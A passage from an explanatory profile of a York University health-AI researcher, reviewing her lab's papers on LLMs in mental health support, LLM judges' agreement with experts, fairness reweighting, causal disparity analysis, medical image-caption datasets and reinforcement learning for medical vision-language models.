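FAIIR and the keyphrase system never write to young people. Kids Help Phone says its service will always be "human to human". Badawi, Laskar and colleagues (2025) make a broader case for LLMs in mental health care in *Position*, an International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) paper with Dolatabadi as last author. They cite a shortage of staff, with the median country having 13 mental health workers per 100,000 people, and argue that LLMs could widen access. They say LLMs should be "co-creators" of care instead of passive assistants, meaning that they should adapt to people and work alongside clinicians without replacing them.

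The paper's best example is HAILEY, a system that helps volunteers on a peer-support platform write more empathetic replies. Raters found replies written with HAILEY more empathetic than replies people wrote alone. But a person still decides what to send, so HAILEY could just as well be called an assistant. The paper also describes LLMs as "augmentative" rather than autonomous, which makes the shift it proposes smaller than the title suggests.

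The proposed SAFE-i guidelines (Supportive, Adaptive, Fair, and Ethical Implementation) cover ethical data, model engineering and introduction into real services. The proposed HAAS-e framework (Human-AI Alignment and Safety Evaluation) is for testing the resulting systems on four criteria: trustworthiness, fairness, empathy and helpfulness. Its four new metrics cover agreement with human experts, cultural sensitivity, personalisation and whether people can act on the advice. It also calls for randomised trials and red teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system fail.

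The most serious objection that Badawi and colleagues discuss is that people will rely too much on LLMs while organisations use them to save money, leaving fewer humans to help those who need long-term care. They respond that LLMs should complement human care, that users should be taught about the models' limits, and that high-risk cases should be passed to professionals. These safeguards are reasonable, but the last one requires available professionals, so it is hardest to provide where staff are scarcest, which is also where the argument for using an LLM is strongest. Their response also gives a health service under financial pressure no reason to keep its human staff.

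The call for better evaluation is easier to support. *Responsible Evaluation of AI for Mental Health* (2026), a review of 135 papers on language technology, found that researchers relied too much on generic metrics and seldom involved mental health professionals.

### Using LLMs to grade replies

Expert evaluation is slow, so researchers often use an LLM instead of a person to rate other models' answers. *When Can We Trust LLMs in Mental Health?* (Badawi, Rahimi et al., 2025) tested whether these LLM judges agree with experts. Dolatabadi was last author, and the co-authors included Frank Rudzicz of Dalhousie University.

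They assembled 10,000 exchanges from three public counselling datasets, each with one message from a person seeking help and one human reply. Nine LLMs also answered every message, bringing the total to 100,000 responses, which the team released as MentalBench. For a second dataset, MentalAlign, three experts with psychiatric training rated the responses to 1,000 of the messages from 1 to 5 on seven attributes. GPT-4o, o4-mini, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash rated the same responses as LLM judges.

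A judge can agree with an expert in two senses. Suppose that an expert gives three replies scores of 2, 3 and 4, and the judge gives them 3, 4 and 5. The judge puts them in the same order but is always one point too generous. The team measured both kinds of agreement with intraclass correlation coefficients. For two raters and n replies, they are:

consistency = (R − E) / (R + E)

absolute agreement = (R − E) / (R + E + 2(J − E)/n)

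R measures how much the replies differ from one another, J measures how much the two raters differ in overall generosity, and E measures the remaining disagreement. In the example, R is 2, J is 1.5 and E is 0. Consistency is 2/2 = 1, while absolute agreement is 2/(2 + 2 × 1.5/3) = 0.67. A user could correct this judge by subtracting one point from every score, but this kind of correction wouldn't help if a judge ranked the replies in the wrong order.

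The table gives the range across the four judges. The last column is the judge's average score minus the experts'.

| Attribute | Consistency | Absolute agreement | Judge minus experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guidance | 0.85 to 0.95 | 0.48 to 0.84 | +0.25 to +0.77 |
| Informativeness | 0.86 to 0.92 | 0.68 to 0.92 | −0.14 to +0.46 |
| Relevance | 0.31 to 0.73 | 0.14 to 0.74 | +0.05 to +0.43 |
| Safety | 0.26 to 0.69 | 0.12 to 0.60 | +0.12 to +0.25 |
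| Empathy | 0.84 to 0.91 | 0.29 to 0.50 | +0.58 to +0.82 |
| Helpfulness | 0.73 to 0.90 | 0.39 to 0.74 | +0.43 to +0.75 |
| Understanding | 0.36 to 0.87 | 0.18 to 0.81 | +0.03 to +0.40 |

All four judges ranked guidance and informativeness much as the experts did. They also ranked empathy well but gave it scores that were far too high. Their consistency on safety was mostly poor.

The good results apply to ranking models against each other, which is easier than grading individual replies. The team averaged each model's scores over 1,000 conversations before calculating the coefficients, so random errors largely cancelled out. On individual replies, GPT-4o's guidance scores typically differed from the experts' by about 1.2 points on a five-point scale. Badawi and colleagues call a high coefficient with a narrow margin of error "suitable for clinical use", which goes too far. Such a judge could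 help a developer choose between models, but it could not reliably decide whether a particular reply was good enough to send.

### Why the safety scores were unreliable

The team suggests that judging safety may take expertise that LLMs lack. The experts rated nearly all the models as safe, with averages from 4.46 to 4.96, so the cause may instead be that there was little difference for a judge to detect.

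For GPT-4o's safety ratings, R was 0.045 and E was 0.016, giving a consistency of about 0.48. For its guidance ratings, R was 0.681 and E was 0.056, giving 0.85. Safety had less leftover disagreement (E) than guidance, but the models also differed less on safety (R). If they had differed as much on safety as on guidance, the same leftover disagreement would have given a consistency of 0.95.

The judges were still too lenient on safety, with o4-mini giving an average score of 4.97 where the experts gave 4.72. The study contained too few unsafe replies to show whether a judge can detect one. A better test would include many replies that experts had already identified as dangerous and count how many the judge missed. Until someone runs such a test, people need to check safety themselves.

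Each coefficient in the study rests on only nine sets of replies, so the margins of error are wide. For o4-mini on safety, the 95% interval runs from 0.08 to 0.70. The team labelled reliability "good", "moderate" or "poor" by dividing the range of observed interval widths into thirds, so some results would have been labelled "good" even if all of them were imprecise.

The expert scores are uncertain too. The reported 80 to 170 hours is about enough time for one person to read each conversation once, so the three experts probably divided the work. If so, their ratings cannot be used to measure how often experts disagree. An LLM had also rewritten some of the source material, including the records of 260 counselling sessions, so the messages may be tidier than those a crisis line receives.

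The LLM judges' tendency to score higher than humans may not carry over to other tasks. In *StoryMI* (2026), a study of artificial therapy dialogues, LLM judges gave uniformly high scores, while human experts' scores varied more. Yet for the depth of dialogues written by Llama, the judges gave 3.84 and the humans 4.96. Anyone correcting an LLM judge's scores would need new human ratings for each task.

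Newer models have replaced those in MentalBench. *TRUSTMH-BENCH* (Xiong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models, including GPT-5.1, on eight aspects of trustworthiness in mental health, and none did well on all eight. It also used an LLM judge to rate how well the models responded to people in crisis, but MentalAlign leaves the reliability of that kind of judgement in doubt.

### Human ratings of the same models

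Badawi, Laskar and colleagues (2026) used only human raters in *Assessing the Quality of Mental Health Support in LLM Responses*. The nine models from MentalBench answered 500 messages drawn from the same three datasets. Two raters with psychiatric training, both co-authors, scored the 4,500 replies without knowing which model had written each one.

| Attribute | Average score (1 to 5) | Group |
|---|---|---|
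| Safety | 4.89 | Cognitive |
| Interpretation | 4.85 | Affective |
| Informativeness | 4.11 | Cognitive |
| Helpfulness | 4.06 | Affective |
| Empathy | 4.03 | Affective |
| Guidance | 3.80 | Cognitive |

The team's main conclusion is that LLMs have a "cognitive-affective gap", meaning that they give sound information but respond less reliably to emotion. The average scores do not support this, since the three cognitive attributes average 4.27 and the three affective ones 4.31. The lowest score is for guidance, a cognitive attribute. The models were good at avoiding harm and understanding what the person meant, but weaker at offering practical next steps, empathy and reassurance.

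The models also differed in ways the averages don't show. GPT-4o scored 3 or below on safety for 0.4% of its replies, or two in 500, compared with 10% for Qwen-2.5, a smaller open model. A service choosing a model would need to know how often each one fails, because even a rare unsafe reply could reach someone in crisis.

In both studies, the models answered a single message, whereas a conversation with a distressed teenager may last an hour and the danger may emerge only gradually. The raters judged only the text of the replies, so their scores cannot show whether the people who wrote the messages would have felt better or sought further help.

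## The York University lab: fairness, medical images and open data

Dolatabadi probably moved to York in 2023, but the exact date is uncertain. *Faculty of Health professors bring new perspectives on well-being* (2023), on York's news site, YFile, names the 12 people who joined the faculty that fall. She isn't among them, so she may have started slightly before or after. According to Sunshine List Stats, she was paid about the same in 2024 as in 2025, which suggests she was at York for all of 2024.

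Dolatabadi's main post is in York's Faculty of Health, but she also works with computing students through her cross-appointment in the Lassonde School of Engineering. The i4Health lab has about a dozen members. Of its seven graduate students, four study computing or engineering and three study health. One of the health students is trying to identify high-risk older patients in emergency departments, and another studies how missing data on race affects health disparities. The lab has also had a master's student from the University of Toronto, where Dolatabadi has her other cross-appointment.

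Both of the lab's postdoctoral researchers trained as engineers. Abeer Badawi led the recent mental health papers. Arash Rasti Meymandi works on evaluating models that combine several kinds of data, and Dolatabadi supervises him jointly with Angela Cheung of University Health Network.

Buksa Associates lists four grants. One is a Discovery Grant from NSERC, Canada's science and engineering research council, for work that the Vector Institute describes as deep learning on multiple kinds of health data. The Canadian Institutes of Health Research awarded another through its centre for pandemic preparedness. The other two are seed grants, one from the research network Long COVID Web and one from Connected Minds, a York-led programme on technology and society.

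### The research programme

York University describes two directions for Dolatabadi's research. The first is how the design of health AI combines with social conditions, such as income and housing, to produce unequal outcomes. The lab looks for causes in the data, in what people choose to use a model for, and in how researchers evaluate it. For example, a model could be equally accurate for everyone in a hospital's records and still widen a health gap, because people who cannot reach the hospital are not in the records.

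The second direction is to build models that avoid these harms. The plan includes building models that combine images, genetic data and other records, developing open-source tools for reducing bias, and agreeing on evaluation standards with clinicians, social scientists, ethicists and patients. The lab has published on the first two, but has so far tested its fairness methods only outside health care.

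### Changing how much each error counts

Training a model means adjusting it to reduce its loss, a number that grows as a prediction gets further from the right answer. Ordinary training minimises the average loss over everyone, so a group that makes up 1% of the data has little influence and the model may serve it badly. Xu and Dolatabadi (2025), in *A Flexible Fairness Framework with Surrogate Loss Reweighting for Addressing Sociodemographic Disparities*, replace each person's loss ℓ with

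(1 + ℓ)^(1 + β) / (1 + β)

and then minimise

α₀ × (average for group 0) + α₁ × (average for group 1).

The two α values add up to 1 and set the weight of each group. A developer can make them equal or match them to the groups' sizes. The β value, which can differ between groups, sets how much more a large error counts than a small one. When β is 0 and the α values match the groups' sizes, the method is the same as ordinary training.

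Suppose the data cover 900 men with a loss of 0.2 each and 100 women with a loss of 1.0 each, and α matches the group sizes. In each training step, the formula multiplies a person's influence by (1 + ℓ)^β. The women have 10% of the influence when β is 0. If β is raised to 2, the multiplier is 1.44 for each man and 4 for each woman, so the women's share rises to 24%. If predictions for the women improve, their loss falls and the extra weight shrinks.

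The formula raises the weight of any badly predicted case, whatever the reason. Mislabeled records usually have a high loss too, so a large β could give them the most weight in training.

Xu and Dolatabadi tested the method on census income data, records used to predict reoffending, and pictures of clothing. In the income data, they compared people with and without doctorates. The table shows the gaps between these groups, in percentage points, for a simple model that predicts who earns over $50,000. Minimax training, the extreme option, minimises the loss for whichever group is worse off.

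| Training | Gap in accuracy | Gap in share predicted to earn over $50,000 | Gap in recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary (β = 0) | 17.5 | 28.5 | 10.4 |
| β = 1 | 15.9 | 31.5 | 13.1 |
| β = 2 | 14.5 | 34.5 | 16.0 |
| Minimax | 8.1 | 48.3 | 32.2 |

As the gap in accuracy narrows, the other two widen. Xu and Dolatabadi acknowledge that fairness measures can conflict. The choice between them would matter a great deal in medicine. In a screening programme, a gap in recall means the model misses disease more often in one group, and a hospital that chose β based on accuracy alone could widen that gap.

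The improvement in accuracy is also small. The test data included only 181 people with doctorates, so a three-point narrowing represents about five people. People with doctorates are a minority in the data, but they are not generally disadvantaged.

Overall accuracy was higher than with ordinary training, which is surprising because making groups more equal usually lowers accuracy. One possible reason is that β also makes the training steps larger. All the models trained for a fixed number of steps, so the ordinary one may still have been improving when training stopped.

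### Asking why groups differ

Reweighting can narrow a gap without showing what causes it. In *Practical Guide for Causal Pathways and Sub-group Disparity Analysis* (2024), Kohankhaki, Raza and colleagues, including Dolatabadi as last and corresponding author, tried to divide the gap between racial groups into three parts. The direct effect is how much the outcome would change if only race changed. The indirect effect passes through things that race may influence, such as education or occupation. The spurious part comes from factors, such as age, that are associated with both race and the outcome but not caused by race.

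They used the same census data and 466,566 home loan records from Washington State. The figures are in percentage points, and a positive number means the first group named has the advantage.

| Comparison | Total gap | Direct | Indirect | Spurious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income over $50,000, White and non-White | 10.4 | 1.5 | 3.2 | 5.7 |
| Loan approval, White and non-White | 4.1 | 5.5 | −0.5 | −0.9 |
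| Loan approval, non-Asian and Asian | 0.5 | 3.0 | −0.9 | −1.7 |

In the last row, lenders approved Asian and non-Asian applicants at almost the same rate, so comparing approval rates alone would reveal no problem. But the analysis estimates a three-point direct disadvantage for Asian applicants, which the other two parts mostly cancel out.

The estimate depends on having measured everything relevant. The loan analysis included income and loan amount but not credit history, so any effect of credit history that the other variables don't capture could be counted as "direct". Kohankhaki and colleagues warn that their simple causal diagram may leave out real relationships.

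They also sorted people by the estimated direct effect of race and tested an ordinary classifier on each subgroup. In the loan comparison of White and non-White applicants, accuracy was 0.68 in the subgroup with the largest effect and 0.76 overall. In one subgroup of the income data, precision differed by 0.5 between White and non-White people. That result may rest on very few non-White people, because the published percentages are consistent with as few as 52 in the subgroup, and only a fifth of the data was used for testing.

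The same analysis could help a hospital decide what to fix. If a model underestimates illness in one group because its members get fewer tests, reweighting the loss would not supply the missing tests.

### Turning journal figures into training data

A vision-language model takes both images and text, such as a scan and a question about it. Training one requires millions of images with descriptions, and hospitals can rarely share theirs. Medical journals publish many images with captions, and PubMed Central, a free archive of biomedical papers, offers a large share of them for reuse.

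*Advancing Medical Representation Learning Through High-Quality Data* (Baghbanzadeh, Fallahpour and colleagues, 2025) introduced Open-PMC, a dataset built from this archive. Negin Baghbanzadeh is one of Dolatabadi's students, and Dolatabadi supervised the project with Arash Afkanpour of Vector. The team processed over four million papers and extracted 16.7 million images with captions. A search for medical keywords reduced these to 880,294.

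Many of the remaining figures had several panels. If panel A is a chest X-ray and panel B is a microscope slide, a model trained on the whole figure cannot easily learn which words describe which picture. The team used one program to cut figures into panels and another to discard charts and other non-medical pictures, which left 2.2 million images. GPT-4o split the captions by panel, and software matched each piece to its image by panel letter. Where the software found no letter, the panel kept the whole caption. Because a caption may be as brief as "Example of skin lesion", a smaller LLM summarised the passages about each figure in the paper's main text.

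Baghbanzadeh, Ashkezari and colleagues (2025) describe a larger version of the dataset in *Open-PMC-18M*. To train a better panel splitter, the team made 500,000 artificial figures by arranging single images in grids, so they knew the correct borders. The splitter had an F1 of 0.9996 on artificial figures but 0.74 on a benchmark of real ones, where an earlier program scored 0.65. The team applied it to 6 million figures and kept 18 million panels. This time, each panel received the full caption of its original figure, so the text may also describe neighbouring panels.

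### Quality against quantity

The teams trained models to match images with captions. In a batch of N pairs, the model gives every image a similarity score with every caption. The loss for image i is

−log [ exp(sᵢᵢ/τ) / Σₖ exp(sᵢₖ/τ) ]

where sᵢᵢ is its score with its own caption, sᵢₖ is its score with caption k, and τ controls how strongly the loss punishes close rivals. The loss is low when the right caption scores well above the others. A second term does the same for each caption.

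The main test was to find the right caption for a new image, or the right image for a caption, in three collections of chest X-rays, tissue slides and eye images. The score was the share of cases in which the right match ranked in the top 200. Random ordering would score about 0.05.

| Training data | Pairs | Panels split? | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| BIOMEDICA | Filtered from 24 million | No | 0.139 |
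| PMC-15M | 15 million | No | 0.167 |
| Open-PMC | 2.2 million | Yes | 0.162 |
| PMC-6M | 6 million | No | 0.212 |
| Open-PMC-18M | 18 million | Yes | 0.216 |

The Open-PMC paper reports an average score of 0.170 for its own dataset, just ahead of PMC-15M. That average seems to combine two models, because its scores for tissue slides are identical to those of a version trained without the summaries of the main text. The table uses the full version's average, which the paper gives elsewhere. By that average, Open-PMC came close to PMC-15M, a dataset seven times its size, but did not beat it.

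PMC-6M contains the same 6 million figures before splitting, so comparing it with Open-PMC-18M shows the combined effect of splitting and the filtering that followed. The gain is only 0.004, and the unsplit version did better on chest X-rays. But PMC-6M scored far higher than PMC-15M, which is larger and contains many charts and other non-medical pictures. Removing irrelevant images may therefore matter more than splitting relevant ones, although part of the difference could come from how other researchers trained the PMC-15M model.

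Splitting helped more when the models had to name what an image showed. In the first study, with equal numbers of pairs, it raised F1 on all five radiology tasks by 1 to 10 points. In the second, average F1 rose from 46 to 51 for microscopy and from 30 to 37 for radiology, but scores fell on three tasks that involved identifying organs in CT scans. Baghbanzadeh and colleagues call for more tests in radiology, which seems right given the mixed results.

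### When reinforcement learning helps

A model trained to match images to captions still has to be taught to answer questions. Developers often do this with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns from examples with answers, followed by reinforcement learning (RL), in which it tries its own answers and a program rewards the correct ones. *When Does RL Help Medical VLMs?* (Jeddi, Shaban and colleagues, 2026) examined what each stage contributes. Dolatabadi was the sixth of seven authors, and the last was Babak Taati, her collaborator on the gait studies.

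They compared accuracy on a single answer with Pass@K, the chance that at least one of K sampled answers is right. If each sample has a probability p of being right,

Pass@K = 1 − (1 − p)^K.

A model that is right 10% of the time has a Pass@16 of 81%, meaning an 81% chance of at least one correct answer in 16 attempts. The idea is that reinforcement learning can only reward answers the model sometimes gives, so a model with low accuracy but a high Pass@K still produces correct answers to reward.

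The team first checked whether the models could detect the relevant features. For blood cells, a simple classifier attached to the vision part of a general model, Qwen2.5-VL, was right 96% of the time. When the whole model answered in words, it was right 13% of the time, about the same as guessing among eight cell types. OctoMed, a related model fine-tuned for medicine, reached 76%. QoQ-Med, a medical model trained with reinforcement learning, reached 14%. Other groups built these two models with different data, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the training method.

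In the next experiment, Jeddi and colleagues applied reinforcement learning to Qwen and OctoMed, training on one task each from radiology, microscopy and photography. Accuracy improved on the training task and on very similar ones, such as another view of the same organs, but hardly changed on other types of image. Pass@16 sometimes fell, especially when the starting model had no medical fine-tuning. The team concluded that reinforcement learning mainly makes a model more consistent at what it can already do.

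Lai, Zhong and colleagues (2025) were more optimistic in *Med-R1*, concluding that reinforcement learning improves medical reasoning and helps it generalise. The two conclusions can be partly reconciled, since a model that becomes more consistent will also score better on new questions that it could already answer some of the time. Jeddi's team would expect the gains to shrink as the images become less familiar.

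The accuracy results are easier to trust than the Pass@K results, because random guessing can score well on Pass@K when the questions are multiple-choice. Guessing among four options has a Pass@16 of 99%, and among 11 options it still has 78%. A high Pass@K score may therefore mean that the model varies its guesses, and a fall after reinforcement learning may mean only that it has stopped guessing.

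Jeddi and colleagues recommend measuring Pass@K first, adding fine-tuning if it is low, and using reinforcement learning only once it is high enough. They applied this approach to OctoMed with 8,000 questions, and its average score on six benchmarks rose from 62.2 to 64.9. These results show that reinforcement learning helped a well-prepared model, but not how much the preparation mattered, because they did not put Qwen through the same final training.

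### Training a model to explain its answers

Baghbanzadeh, Sarkar and colleagues, including Dolatabadi as last author, released about 450,000 medical image questions with written reasoning in *OpenMedReason* (2026). Each explanation names the type of image, describes what is visible, interprets it and justifies the answer. The team aimed to base the reasoning on what scientists had written about the image, so that a model would not just learn to imitate another model.

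That is true of only part of the dataset. About 196,000 questions come from Open-PMC-18M. The other 254,000 come from existing question sets, and the LLM GPT-5 mini wrote the reasoning for them. Even for the first group, OctoMed drafted the explanations from the paper's text, and GPT-5 mini rewrote and checked them.

The team fine-tuned Qwen on the questions and then used reinforcement learning. The table shows accuracy in percent.

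| Test | Before | Fine-tuned without Open-PMC questions | Fine-tuned on everything | With reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The team's own benchmark | 47.1 | 48.2 | 77.4 | 78.5 |
| Four benchmarks similar to the training data | 60.5 | 66.4 | 67.4 | 69.2 |
| Two less familiar benchmarks | 29.0 | 29.8 | 32.3 | 32.5 |

The reported 20% relative improvement includes results on the team's own benchmark, which the team made by the same process as the training questions. Without that benchmark, the improvement is about 14%, and the average score on the other six benchmarks (57.0) is slightly below OctoMed's (57.2), although OctoMed used far more medical data.

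On the two less familiar benchmarks, the questions from journal papers added 2.5 points and reinforcement learning added almost nothing, much as Jeddi and colleagues would predict. The 2.5-point gain is good evidence that the new questions are useful. To show that the gain came from the papers' reasoning, the team would need to train on the same questions with reasoning generated by an LLM.

An internist reviewed 100 random cases and found every answer correct and every explanation faithful to the source. With only 100 cases, the true error rate could still be up to about 3%. The internist was also judging answers already supplied, as were the responders who saw FAIIR's tags. GPT-5 mini also wrote the checklists for grading explanations and judged which of two explanations was better, so the reasoning scores could partly reflect that model's biases. Baghbanzadeh and colleagues caution that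 the scores are not evidence that the model is safe for clinical use.

### Her views on openness and the role of AI

In her Sessionize speaker profile, Dolatabadi calls herself an advocate for open-sourcing health foundation models, large models that developers can adapt to many tasks. In the abstract of her talk there, "When Foundation Models Go Open", she argues that open release widens access and makes research safer, fairer and easier to reproduce. The OpenMedReason paper adds that hospitals and universities can study where an open model fails without relying on a company's closed system. The problem with the Open-PMC average supports her case, since anyone can download the data and models to check it.

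One objection is privacy. Patients who agreed to let a journal print their scan may not have expected it to be used to train AI, and nobody can recall a dataset once others have copied it. Another is misuse. The Open-PMC-18M paper warns that someone could adapt its models for clinical use without proper testing, which would pose serious risks.

Dolatabadi's answer in the abstract is good governance: clear documentation, checks on data quality, and development that follows ethical and privacy principles. These measures should help careful users but won't stop a careless one. Her position is strongest for data that are already public, like journal figures. Open models can also protect privacy by letting organizations keep data in-house, as with Llama 3 at Kids Help Phone, but the case for releasing that service's conversations would be much weaker.

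York University describes her research as studying unequal outcomes from the start of a project, including when choosing what to build. She also wants AI to support clinicians. Her biography from Buksa Associates describes foundation models as tools that "complement and strengthen human-centered care", which matches the argument for "co-creators" in her mental health position paper.

The same biography says she emphasises "model alignment". In AI safety, alignment usually means making an AI system pursue the goals its developers or users intend, and people often discuss it in relation to very powerful systems. The biography doesn't define the term, but uses it in the context of adopting AI safely in health systems, so it probably means making a model's behaviour fit the needs and values of patients and clinicians. The OpenMedReason paper uses the word more narrowly, for the reinforcement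 learning stage of training. Neither use implies a view on catastrophic risks from AI, which she does not discuss in these statements.
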